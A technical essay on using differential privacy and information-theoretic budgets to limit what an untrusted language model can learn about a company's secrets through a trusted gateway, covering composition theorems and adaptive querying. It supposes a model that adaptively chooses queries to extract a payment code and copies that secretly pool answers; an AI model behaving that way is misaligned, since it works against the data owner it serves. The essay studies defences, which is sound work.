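# Cumulative information budgets for untrusted AI models

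## The setting and the basic terms

A cumulative information budget limits how much one party may learn about a secret over a series of interactions. An ordinary access rule permits or refuses each message separately, but a budget covers the total, because answers that each reveal almost nothing can together reveal the whole secret. The main tools for this accounting are information theory, which measures information in bits, and differential privacy, which computer scientists developed in the 2000s to protect people whose records are in databases. The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature, with deployments at large technology companies and the Census Bureau, though it still lacks common standards. An organisation could apply the same tools to an AI model that it wants to use but does not trust.

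Suppose a company holds a table of 1,000 employee records and a six-digit code that authorises payments, and wants to use a powerful language model to debug its payroll software. The company treats the model as untrusted, meaning it assumes that the model, or the service that runs it, remembers and combines whatever it receives. A trusted program called the gateway sits between the company and the model, holds the table and the code, and controls what goes into each message to the model. Over some months the model sends thousands of requests. Many have nothing to do with the table or the code, but others concern, for example, how many employees earn above a certain threshold, or whether a payment failed because a script dropped the code's leading zero. A release is a reply that depends on the table or the code. The transcript is everything the model receives over the whole period.

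Each of these questions is reasonable in isolation, but twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities. There are only a million six-digit codes, so a model that chose its questions well would have the code after twenty truthful answers. Statistics about the table carry a similar risk. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives the example of counting how many people in a dataset have some sensitive trait, then how many have the trait and are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists. Neither count names anyone, but if the dataset includes exactly one such saxophonist, subtracting the second count from the first shows whether that person has the trait.

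In the privacy literature, a trusted curator holds the data and an analyst, usually a person, sends queries. The theory treats the analyst as a possible adversary. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, had in mind a human analyst who decides what to ask next after seeing the last result. In the gateway setting, the gateway is the curator and the model is the analyst. The mathematics does not depend on the analyst being human, and language models already do this work. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, survey agents (language models that act through software tools) that write their own database queries, read the rows that come back and save notes for later. Most of the adversaries in their survey are outside the agent, such as someone who plants instructions in a document the agent will read, whereas in the gateway setting the adversary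 is the agent itself.

### The provider and the model

The company may consider either the provider or the model "untrusted". The provider is the firm and the staff whose computers run the model. The model's behaviour could be harmful even if every employee of the provider is honest. Good technical protection exists against the provider, but much less of it helps against the model.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes the usual protection, a trusted execution environment, which is a region of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the operating system cannot read its memory. The hardware signs a proof of which code is running inside, and the customer can check it before sending anything. *Confidential Prompting* (Gim, Li and Zhong, 2024) proposes a variant that keeps the user's prompt inside a sealed virtual machine while the provider's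 own hardware does much of the text generation. *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large service that Apple built on related principles. The user's device encrypts a request so that only verified servers can open it, and not even Apple's administrators can see the contents.

All of these designs leave the model with the plain text. Running a language model means multiplying its weights (the numbers set by training) by numbers that represent the input, so the computation needs the input itself. Apple concludes that complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option" for this reason. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it, could avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI at this scale. Their stated goal is that nobody should have access "except the data owner and the AI model itself", which leaves a company that distrusts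 the model unprotected from it.

Homomorphic encryption would not solve the problem even if it were fast. Vadhan points out that cryptographic tools for secure computation prevent leaks of anything except the computation's output, but in data analysis the output itself may disclose too much. The gateway's replies are such outputs. If the model's task requires a reply that reveals whether the code begins with a zero, encryption cannot hide that fact from the model.

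### How information persists between sessions

How much a model can piece together also depends on what information carries over from one interaction to the next. The shortest-lived store is the context, which is the text available to the model during a session, along with intermediate results that the hardware caches as the model processes that text. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class this cache as short-term memory, which is precise but limited by the size of the context window and lost when the session ends. They also list newer designs, such as Titans, that update some of their own parameters during use and can hold information for much longer.

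Most of what users experience as memory is stored outside the model. Software saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the context of a later one. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a system that "remembers" a user as one designed to read selected notes. Such notes can outlast the conversation they came from. According to Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, OpenAI's help pages show that a summary built from a deleted ChatGPT conversation can survive for 30 more days. The company's own files can also carry information between conversations, without anyone intending it. For example, the model might write a comment into a program on Monday and see it again on Friday when the gateway shows it that program.

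Providers may also keep logs of conversations and train on them. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep the data indefinitely. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* notes that business customers typically get stronger protection, so a company with a negotiated contract may be better placed than a consumer. Training is how a conversation can reach the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of a deployed frontier model are frozen, so praise or correction during a chat does not alter them. However, the next version can follow quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes collecting billions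 of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, turning them into reward signals and adjusting all the model's weights, with a new version as often as every five hours. The model would probably not retain a six-digit code that appeared once in that much data, but I would not base a security argument on that.

Finally, copies of a model can share information. A provider can run thousands of copies at once, and Lahjouji and Colaco point out that information that is harmless when one agent holds it can become revealing when several agents pool it. If twenty copies each have one honest answer and can communicate with each other, together they have the payment code.

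Without any of these routes, nothing accumulates across sessions. Each session starts from the same weights and an empty context, so what the model can infer in session 5,000 depends only on the messages in that session. If the gateway gave one yes-or-no answer per session, the model would never hold more than one bit about the code, although thousands of requests within a single long session would still add up. Apple designed its system to come close to this. It deletes each request once the reply has gone out, leaves out general-purpose logging, and discards the disk's encryption keys at every reboot. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* reports an extension of the same design to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips. Secure hardware can therefore help against an untrusted model by keeping it from retaining information between sessions, even though it cannot stop the model from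 reading that information during a session.

Few customers can verify how much a rented model retains from their exchanges. The cautious approach is to count the whole transcript, as if the model retained all of it. If it retains less, the count overstates the information available to the model, which is safer than understating it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the process that produces a release. It is not a property of any particular reply. Call the process M, a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a partly random answer. Two datasets x and x′ are neighbouring if they differ in one record. In the definition that Vadhan gives, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set T of possible replies,

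Pr[M(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ T] + δ.

When δ is zero, changing one employee's record alters the probability of any reply by at most a factor of e^ε. For small ε that factor is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 10 per cent. Theorists prefer the exponential because they can then multiply the factors of successive releases by adding the ε values.

The δ term allows for a small probability that the protection fails altogether, and it has to be very small. Vadhan considers a procedure that, half of the time, publishes one randomly chosen record in full. For a table of n records, it satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2n). For the company's 1,000 employees, δ is only 0.0005, yet the procedure discloses somebody's complete file on about half of requests.

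The privacy loss of a particular reply y is the logarithm of how much likelier that reply is under one dataset than under its neighbour:

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] ).

A positive privacy loss is evidence for x, and a negative one is evidence for x′. When δ is zero, ε-differential privacy holds exactly when the privacy loss is between −ε and ε for every possible reply. The definition extends from one reply to a whole transcript, and composition theorems bound the transcript's total privacy loss using the bounds for individual replies.

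Applying this to the payment code requires deciding what counts as a record. If the whole code is one record, any two codes are neighbours. After one release at ε = 0.1, a model that began with all million codes equally likely could then name the right code with a probability of at most 1.105 in a million. If each digit is its own record, two codes may differ in six records, and the bound between them weakens to 6ε, which is a factor of about 1.8 at ε = 0.1. Vadhan calls the general rule group privacy. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records.

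Differential privacy restricts what the model learns because of one record, but the model can still learn facts about the table as a whole. If the secret is the company's average salary, differential privacy at the level of single employees does little to hide it. Vadhan also warns that differential privacy is useless when the aim is to act on a specific individual's data. Any step that needs the actual code, such as authorising a payment, therefore has to happen inside the gateway.

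### Randomised response on one bit

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, the simplest differentially private procedure, in the 1960s for surveys on sensitive subjects, before the theory of differential privacy existed. In the version that Damien Desfontaines describes in his thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, each respondent secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes or no according to the second toss. The answer is true 75 per cent of the time. A given answer is three times as likely from a respondent for whom it is true as from one for whom it is false, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

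Suppose the gateway uses the same method to answer whether the last digit of the code is odd. To reach a chosen ε exactly, it gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the form that Rogers and colleagues use. (The simpler textbook probability, (1 + ε)/2, gives roughly twice the intended ε when ε is small.) For ε = 0.1 the probability is 52.5 per cent, which is equivalent to telling the truth about 5 per cent of the time and tossing a fair coin otherwise.

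By Bayes' rule, the model's odds after an observation equal its odds before it times the ratio of the two likelihoods. The ratio here is e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 or its inverse. A model that started at even odds moves to 52.5 per cent if the reply is "odd" and to 47.5 per cent if it is "even". A model that had reason to start at 10 per cent moves to 10.9 or 9.1 per cent, respectively.

| ε | Chance that the reply is true | Highest belief from a 10% start | Average information about an even-odds bit |
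|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 0.0018 bits |
| 1.1 (two coins) | 75% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 0.94 bits |

No differentially private procedure leaks more about which of two neighbouring datasets is real than randomised response with the same ε and δ. This follows from a theorem that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved and Rogers and colleagues restate. For any differentially private procedure and any two neighbouring datasets, one can reproduce the procedure's replies by running randomised response on a single bit that records which dataset is real, and then processing the result. When δ is above zero, the randomised response also reveals the bit outright with probability δ.

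### Mutual information

The last column of the table uses a different measure. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the secret from seeing the transcript. Uncertainty here means entropy, which for N equally likely possibilities is log₂ N bits, or just under 20 bits for the payment code. If S is the secret and T the transcript,

I(S; T) = H(S) − H(S | T),

where H(S) is the entropy beforehand and H(S | T) the average entropy that remains. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

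Mutual information is an average that depends on how likely each secret was to begin with, so it can stay small even when a rare reply gives away a great deal. If the gateway truthfully answers whether the code begins with a zero, the reply is yes one time in ten, which leaves 100,000 candidates and removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise the reply is no, which removes 0.15 bits. The mutual information is the weighted average of the two, 0.47 bits. Differential privacy instead limits the worst case over neighbouring datasets. The privacy loss of the same exchange is infinite, because "yes" is certain under one code and impossible under another, and no finite ε covers it unless δ is 1.

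### Why the adversary's intelligence does not matter

Post-processing is any computation on a mechanism's output that does not use the secret again. If a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and F is any function, fixed or randomised, then applying F to the output of M is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. Vadhan's proof starts with a fixed F. The result of F lands in a given set exactly when the output of M lands in the set of outputs that F maps there, and the inequality that defines differential privacy already holds for every set of outputs. A randomised F is a random choice among fixed functions, and averaging the inequality over that choice preserves it.

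Everything the untrusted model does with its transcript is an F of this kind. It may think for a year, use methods nobody has invented yet, or hand the transcript to a more capable successor, but none of this changes the likelihood ratio, which the gateway's random choices determine. Most encryption, by contrast, is secure only against an adversary with limited computing power. The guarantee also holds however much background knowledge the adversary has. In Desfontaines's thesis, the attacker may know every record except the target's.

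A capable model may still start with better guesses. If it guesses that people choose dates as codes, it can begin with a few thousand likely candidates instead of a million. Differential privacy limits how far a release can change the model's odds, whatever they were at the start. The definition of post-processing also requires that F not access the secret again. If the gateway takes longer to reply when the code begins with a zero, and the model can time the reply, the delay is a second release. The guarantee covers that release only if the analysis of M included the delay.

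## Composition theorems and how separate leaks add up

The choice of composition theorem matters a great deal over a long interaction. If the gateway answers 10,000 questions at ε = 0.01 each, the simplest theorem bounds the total at ε = 100, which rules out almost nothing. Sharper theorems bound the same total at less than ε = 6.

The classical theorems apply when the gateway draws fresh randomness for every release and fixes the number of releases and their privacy parameters before the interaction starts. The model may still choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

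### Basic composition

If release i is (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differentially private, then k releases together are differentially private with

ε_total = ε₁ + … + ε_k and δ_total = δ₁ + … + δ_k.

When all k releases have the same parameters ε and δ, the totals are kε and kδ. For δ = 0, the proof uses the fact that the noise in each reply is independent, so the probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its replies. Changing one record multiplies each of those probabilities by at most e^ε, and so multiplies their product by at most e^(kε).

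*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows with an example that this sum cannot be improved if δ must stay at zero. In a gateway version of the example, the gateway publishes k headcounts and adds Laplace noise to each, a random number drawn from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and exponentially falling tails. One employee belongs to every group counted, so removing that employee's record would lower each count by one. If all k noise values are positive, every reply has the largest possible privacy loss, all in the same direction, and the total is exactly kε. The probability of this is 2^−k, or about 6 × 10^−61 for 200 counts. Basic composition has to allow for this outcome even though it will never happen in practice.

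### Advanced composition and why small losses partly cancel

In 2010 Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the advanced composition theorem, which disregards such freak outcomes as long as their combined probability stays below a chosen δ′. If k releases are each (ε, δ)-differentially private, then together they satisfy differential privacy with

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1) and δ_total = kδ + δ′.

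When ε is small, the first term is much larger than the second until k becomes very large. It grows with the square root of k, so making a hundred times as many queries raises the bound roughly tenfold.

Randomised response shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the model asks 10,000 times whether the last digit of the payment code is odd, and the gateway answers each time at ε = 0.01. Each answer has a 50.25 per cent chance of being true. The privacy loss is +0.01 for a true answer and −0.01 for a false one. The average loss per answer is therefore 0.01 × (0.5025 − 0.4975) = 0.00005, or 1/200 of the maximum.

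After 10,000 answers the average total is 0.5. The standard deviation of a sum of independent terms grows with the square root of their number, so here it is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A total of 3 or 4 would be unusual. The total reaches 100, the maximum that basic composition allows for, only if all 10,000 answers are true, which has a probability of about 10^−2989.

The losses of every ε-differentially private procedure cancel in much the same way. Steinke shows that the privacy loss has a variance of at most ε² and a mean of at most ε²/2. The variance bound holds because the loss always lies between −ε and ε. The mean is small because probabilities must add up to 1. If every possible reply were e^ε times as likely under the real dataset x as under its neighbour x′, the probabilities under x′ would add up to e^−ε, which is less than 1. Some replies must therefore be more likely under x′. In symbols,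 the average of e^−L is 1, where L is the privacy loss. Together with the limits on L, this implies that the mean is at most ε²/2.

A gateway could stop the attack on the last digit by storing its first answer and repeating it, since repetition is post-processing and leaks nothing new. It would be harder to stop a model that asks thousands of different questions whose answers all depend on that digit.

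The δ values accumulate across releases. If each of a million releases independently had a one-in-a-million chance of failing completely, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent. A gateway that expects a million releases should use procedures with δ = 0, or give each release a δ far below one in a million.

### Optimal composition and why it is hard to compute

Advanced composition has the right rate of growth but loose constants. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact answer for releases with identical parameters. Because randomised response is the worst case for any given ε and δ, it is enough to analyse k rounds of it. With δ = 0 for each release, the total loss depends only on the number ℓ of true answers, and equals (2ℓ − k)ε. For any total ε′, the smallest δ′ that the guarantee can have is

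δ′ = Σ C(k, ℓ) · e^(ℓε) / (1 + e^ε)^k · max{0, 1 − e^(ε′ − (2ℓ − k)ε)},

where the sum runs from ℓ = 0 to k and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ answers out of k. The part before the maximum is the probability of exactly ℓ true answers. The maximum is zero for outcomes within the bound ε′ and approaches 1 for outcomes far beyond it.

A real gateway would probably give different releases different values of ε. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, extended the exact formula to this case, but the result is impractical to evaluate. With 200 equal values of ε, the total loss has only 201 possible values, but with 200 different ones, every subset of true answers can produce its own total, and there are 2^200 subsets, or about 1.6 × 10^60. They proved that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting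 all the ways to satisfy a logical formula. An efficient exact method almost certainly does not exist, even when every δ is zero and the ε values have a small sum.

An approximation of the optimal bound is good enough for most purposes. Murtagh and Vadhan adapted a method for counting the solutions of knapsack problems so that it gets as close to the optimum as the user wants in a reasonable time. They built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among several statistics. The extra computation is worthwhile because, for identical releases, they found the optimal bound to be 30 to 40 per cent lower than the advanced theorem's.

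Exact results are also practical to compute in some special cases. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) gives an exact method that takes less computation when a gateway uses only two values of ε. A program then needs to track only how many answers at each value are true. The paper also solves the case where every release satisfies two (ε, δ) guarantees simultaneously. Earlier bounds for that case were close for a few releases but rapidly worsened as the number grew.

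"Optimal" here means optimal given only the ε and δ of each release. The gateway's designers usually know more, such as the exact distribution of the noise, and the accounting methods that have largely replaced these theorems in practice use that knowledge.

### Concentrated differential privacy

Concentrated differential privacy describes each release by a single cost, ρ. Dwork and Rothblum introduced the idea, and Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, gave the version described here, which they call zero-concentrated. A release has cost ρ if its privacy loss L satisfies, for all neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0,

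E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t+1)ρ),

where E stands for the average over the gateway's random choices. A normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ satisfies this with equality. Roughly speaking, the condition makes large losses about as rare as they would be under that normal distribution.

The condition on E[e^(tL)] gives a strict bound. The central limit theorem may seem simpler to apply, but it only shows that a sum of many independent losses is approximately normal, and Steinke explains why this is not precise enough. The error of the approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of releases, so after 10,000 releases it is around 0.01, which is too large to prove that a probability is below one in a million.

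The full rule has three steps:

1. Find the cost of each release. An ε-differentially private release costs at most ρ = ε²/2. If the gateway adds normally distributed (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation σ to a number that one record can change by at most Δ, the cost is ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).
2. Add the costs: ρ_total = ρ₁ + … + ρ_k.
3. Choose δ and convert the total: ε = ρ_total + 2√(ρ_total · ln(1/δ)).

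The costs add because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the exponents on the right-hand side of the condition add. The conversion uses a standard inequality to bound the probability that L exceeds ε by e^(t(t+1)ρ − tε) for any t. With the best choice of t, the bound is e^(−(ε−ρ)²/(4ρ)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula in step 3.

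For example, a headcount changes by at most one when one record changes. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 therefore gives ρ = 1/20,000 = 0.00005, the same as a release at ε = 0.01. Laplace noise at ε = 0.01 has a standard deviation of 141, so Gaussian noise gives a more accurate count for the same ρ.

The privacy loss ρ rises with the square of the number of records that differ. Suppose the company treats each digit of the payment code as a separate record, and 10,000 releases have used up ρ = 0.5 per digit. For two codes that differ in all six digits, the total is ρ = 36 × 0.5 = 18, which converts to ε ≈ 49.5 at δ = 10^−6. Converting the per-digit ρ to (ε, δ) first, then extending that guarantee to the whole code, gives an even weaker result. Bun and Steinke note that an (ε, δ) guarantee becomes vacuous for groups on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε records, which here is two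 or three digits. A gateway that answers yes-or-no questions by randomised response can avoid the problem by treating the whole code as one record.

### Rényi, Gaussian and numerical accounting

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov named in 2017, is related to concentrated differential privacy but more flexible. It sets a separate limit on E[e^(tL)] for each value of t, whereas concentrated differential privacy uses a single number to cover all t. To track the total loss, one adds the limits for each t over all releases, then uses whichever t gives the smallest ε. This helps with procedures whose losses are well behaved only for some values of t, such as training a neural network on small random samples of a dataset. Abadi and colleagues used the method for that purpose in 2016, under the name "moments accountant".

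*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) starts from an adversary who must decide which of two neighbouring datasets is real. The adversary can raise a false alarm or miss the truth, and reducing one error generally increases the other. A trade-off function gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling the datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. For several releases,

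μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

If the gateway adds Gaussian noise, this method is exact. With other kinds of noise, a version of the central limit theorem gives a good approximation when there are many small releases, but not a guaranteed bound.

Numerical accountants compute the entire probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of tracking summary parameters. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) shows that the loss of two procedures together is the sum of their separate losses. The distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions, which a computer can calculate quickly with the fast Fourier transform (FFT). The program rounds the possible losses to a grid, combines the distributions and calculates δ from the upper tail. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021)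 extends the method to series of different procedures. Steinke notes that such accountants can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

Extra precision requires a finer grid and more computing time, but the time needed is falling. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) presents a faster method for training schemes that use each person's data in a random selection of steps. Halving the error multiplied the running time by about four with the previous method, and by little more than two with the new one. At high accuracy, their program was faster by several orders of magnitude.

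### From 200 queries to ten million

The table applies these rules to queries that each have ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, with a total δ of one in a million. The two middle columns are the terms in the concentrated rule's conversion formula, and the last column uses the exact formula of Kairouz and colleagues.

| Queries | Basic composition | Linear term, ρ | Square-root term, 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) | Concentrated rule, total ε | Exact optimum |
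|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 52.6 | 103 | 97 |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 500 | 166 | 666 | 649 |

The 2010 advanced theorem gives 0.76, 6.3 and 153 for the first three rows. The concentrated rule is better mainly because its linear term is half as large.

Basic composition gives the lower total for up to 27 queries, and the concentrated rule does from the 28th on. A total budget of ε = 2 would allow 200 queries under basic composition and about 1,350 under the concentrated rule. The concentrated rule's advantage depends on each query having a small ε. At ε = 2 or more per query, ε²/2 is at least as large as ε, so the concentrated rule never improves on basic composition.

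The linear term comes from the small average loss per query, which always favours the truth and so never cancels. At 10,000 queries, the square-root term still makes up 91 per cent of the total ε. Going from 10,000 to a million queries multiplies the total by 18, where a pure square-root law would multiply it by 10. The linear term overtakes the square-root term when ρ = 4 ln(1/δ), or about 55, after roughly 1.1 million queries. The total ε is then about 110, well past the point where the guarantee stopped being useful.

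### What an epsilon of 2, 6 or 100 permits

Kairouz and colleagues show that (ε, δ)-differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the adversary's two error rates. For any method of deciding between neighbouring datasets,

(false-alarm rate) + e^ε · (miss rate) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same holds with the two rates exchanged. An adversary that makes both errors equally often must therefore be wrong with a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). The next table applies this to a yes-or-no secret that starts at even odds. It also gives the limit for the payment code, treated as one record, when all million codes are equally likely at first and δ is one in a million.

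| Total ε | Highest chance of guessing a yes-or-no secret | Highest chance of naming the payment code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 8 in a million |
| 6 | 99.75% | about 400 in a million |
| 100 | no practical limit | no limit |

An ε of 2 protects a single bit weakly but the code strongly. At an ε of 6, the guarantee allows the model to be nearly certain of the bit, but its chance of naming the code is at most about 1 in 2,500. At an ε of 100, the factor e^ε is about 2.7 × 10^43, so the guarantee rules out nothing of practical interest.

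These figures are upper bounds, and the model may be unable to get close to them. After 10,000 randomised answers about the last digit, the concentrated rule gives ε = 5.8, which would permit more than 99 per cent accuracy. The model's best strategy is to choose the majority answer, which is right about 69 per cent of the time. True answers outnumber false ones by only 50 on average (5,025 to 4,975), and the standard deviation of that lead is 100. No other series of 10,000 releases at ε = 0.01 would allow a better guess, because randomised response is the worst case.

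The gap arises because the total ε describes an unlucky outcome for the company with a probability of about one in a million, while 69 per cent is the success rate over all outcomes. In Gaussian differential privacy, μ is approximately the per-answer ε times √k, which is 1 after 10,000 answers. After a million answers μ is 10, and the majority is wrong only about three times in ten million, so the digit is no longer secret. After 1,350 answers, when the concentrated rule reaches ε = 2, the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time.

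## Adversaries that choose each query after seeing earlier answers

An untrusted model can use each reply to decide what to ask next. If a noisy headcount suggests that somebody in the sales team earns far more than the rest, the model can ask only about that team from then on. The composition theorems cover this behavior because their proofs use a game in which the adversary has more control than a real model would have.

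### The adaptive composition game

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, introduced the setting. In the form that Rogers and colleagues give, with a referee playing the trusted side, the game has four steps:

1. The referee picks a hidden bit b, either 0 or 1, and keeps it for the whole game.
2. In each round, the adversary consults its view, which consists of its own random numbers and all the replies so far. It then names two neighbouring datasets, x⁰ and x¹, and a mechanism that satisfies the ε and δ set for that round.
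3. The referee runs the mechanism on x⁰ if b is 0 and on x¹ if b is 1, using fresh randomness, and gives the adversary the reply.
4. After k rounds, the adversary tries to tell which value b had.

The k releases are (ε, δ)-differentially private under adaptive composition if every adversary's views when b = 0 and when b = 1 satisfy the (ε, δ)-differential privacy inequality in both directions.

For example, the adversary might write two versions of the payroll table that differ only in the salary of one employee, Maria, and request a noisy count of high earners. In the next round, it could use two versions of the sick-leave register that differ only in Maria's entry, because one person's data is often stored in several places. The adversary knows everything in these datasets, and the only thing it doesn't know is the bit b. A real model knows far less, so any limit that holds in the game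 also holds for the model.

The number of rounds and each round's ε and δ are fixed in advance. If the adversary can choose these too, different rules are needed, called privacy filters and odometers.

The adversary may choose any mechanism that actually satisfies the stated ε and δ. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) notes that an implementation must be able to verify this, for instance by attaching verified parameters to each mechanism. Verification is difficult if the model writes its own analysis programs. *Privately Evaluating Untrusted Black-Box Functions* (2025) studies "privacy wrappers", which avoid the need to inspect the program. A wrapper runs the analyst's program on the dataset and some of its subsets, then returns either an approximate answer or a refusal. This output is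 differentially private whatever the program computes.

### Why the losses still add up

Let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities of replies when b is 0 and 1. The probability of a whole series of replies is the product of the probability of each reply given the ones before it. The privacy loss of the series is therefore a sum:

L = Σ ln( P₀(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / P₁(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ).

Given the earlier replies and the adversary's own random numbers, its next choice is fixed and does not depend on b. Each term in the sum is therefore the ordinary privacy loss of one mechanism on one pair of neighbours. If that mechanism is εᵢ-differentially private, the term lies between −εᵢ and εᵢ, whatever happened earlier. Adding these bounds gives basic composition.

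The square-root growth of advanced composition also holds here, although the losses are no longer independent. The adversary can use earlier answers to choose its next query, but whatever the history, the earlier limits on the mean and variance of each loss still apply. The limits on the totals are therefore the same as for queries fixed in advance. The running total of the losses' deviations from their means is a martingale, and standard inequalities limit how far it can move from zero.

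The privacy parameters in Rényi and concentrated differential privacy add up for a similar reason. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) states that the total divergence of two successive interactions is at most the divergence of the first plus the largest divergence the second can have after any outcome of the first.

### Guarantees that fail in combination

A guarantee about one release may not cover that release combined with others. Suppose the last digit of the payment code is 7, or 0111 in binary. The gateway sends the model a random four-bit key, 1010, and later sends the XOR of the digit and the key, 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The key is independent of the code. The second string, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the sixteen possibilities whatever the digit is. Each release on its own therefore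 satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0 and carries zero bits of information about the digit. But anyone who has both can XOR them and recover 0111.

A gateway could do this accidentally by including a masking key in Monday's log file and the masked code in Friday's error report. The composition theorems do not apply because the second release reuses the randomness of the first. Given the key, only one digit could have produced the second string, so its conditional privacy loss is infinite. Likewise, when a budget is measured in bits, the bits of successive releases add up correctly only if each release is measured given the transcript so far.

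Noise can cause the same problem as keys. Suppose two gateway servers start from the same random seed. One copy of the model queries the first server for the number of people with a sensitive trait, and another copy queries the second server for the same count excluding the jazz saxophonist. If both servers add the same noise, subtracting one answer from the other cancels it and reveals whether the saxophonist has the trait.

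Guarantees that hold only on average over earlier replies fail too. *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan, 2024) gives an artificial example. With δ set to one in a million, the mechanism's first reply includes a random number between 1 and a million. If the next query is that number, the mechanism publishes the entire dataset. An adversary that must fix its queries in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the number, so the mechanism is private against it. An adaptive adversary copies the number from the first reply and obtains the dataset every time.

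### Many copies and interleaved sessions

If the gateway draws fresh randomness for every reply, the game already covers copies of a model that query in parallel and pool their answers. Copies that share everything count as one adversary, and twenty copies that ask one question each get no more information than one copy that asks twenty.

The protection depends on whether the copies also share one budget. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (Lyu, 2022) considers k analysts who each have a separate (ε, δ) quota and secretly coordinate their questions. Their joint ε grows roughly with √k. If 100 copies each have a quota of ε = 0.1, the concentrated rule gives a total of about 5.8 at δ = 10^−6. For 1,000 copies the total is about 21.6, which is too weak to protect even the six-digit code. A quota per copy therefore does little against a provider that can start as many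 copies as it likes, but the number of copies makes no difference if they all share a single budget.

Coordination is harder to analyse when the gateway's replies depend on a secret state that it keeps between questions. In the sparse vector technique, a well-known example, the gateway adds noise to a threshold once, keeps the result secret, and compares a series of noisy counts with it. It can report "below" any number of times for one fixed privacy loss, and stops after a set number of "above" replies. The calculated loss is low only when one analyses the whole session together. Henzinger and colleagues point out that counting the loss for each reply separately would multiply ε by the number of questions.

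Now suppose that two copies of the model each have such a session open. If the first session ended before the second began, the analysis would be easy. *Concurrent Composition Theorems for Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Zhang, 2022) explains that we could then treat the first session's answers as a fixed part of the adversary's strategy in the second. But when the copies alternate, a question in either session can depend on answers from the other, so neither session faces a fixed strategy. The guarantee for each session assumed an adversary that interacted only with that session.

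In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Vadhan and Wang note that standard versions can lose this secrecy when one prover takes part in several proofs at once.

Interleaving gives the adversary no extra advantage under differential privacy, as Vadhan and Wang proved in 2021 for sessions with δ = 0. For any two neighbouring datasets, a simulator can reproduce an ε-differentially private session from one bit of randomised response. The simulator receives this noisy bit at the start and does not access the data again, but its replies have exactly the same probabilities as the real session's for every adversary. So k noisy bits, all drawn before the first question, can replace k interleaved sessions. Everything after that, including any coordination between copies, is post-processing, so the total leakage is at most that of k rounds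 of randomised response, which the optimal composition theorem already gives.

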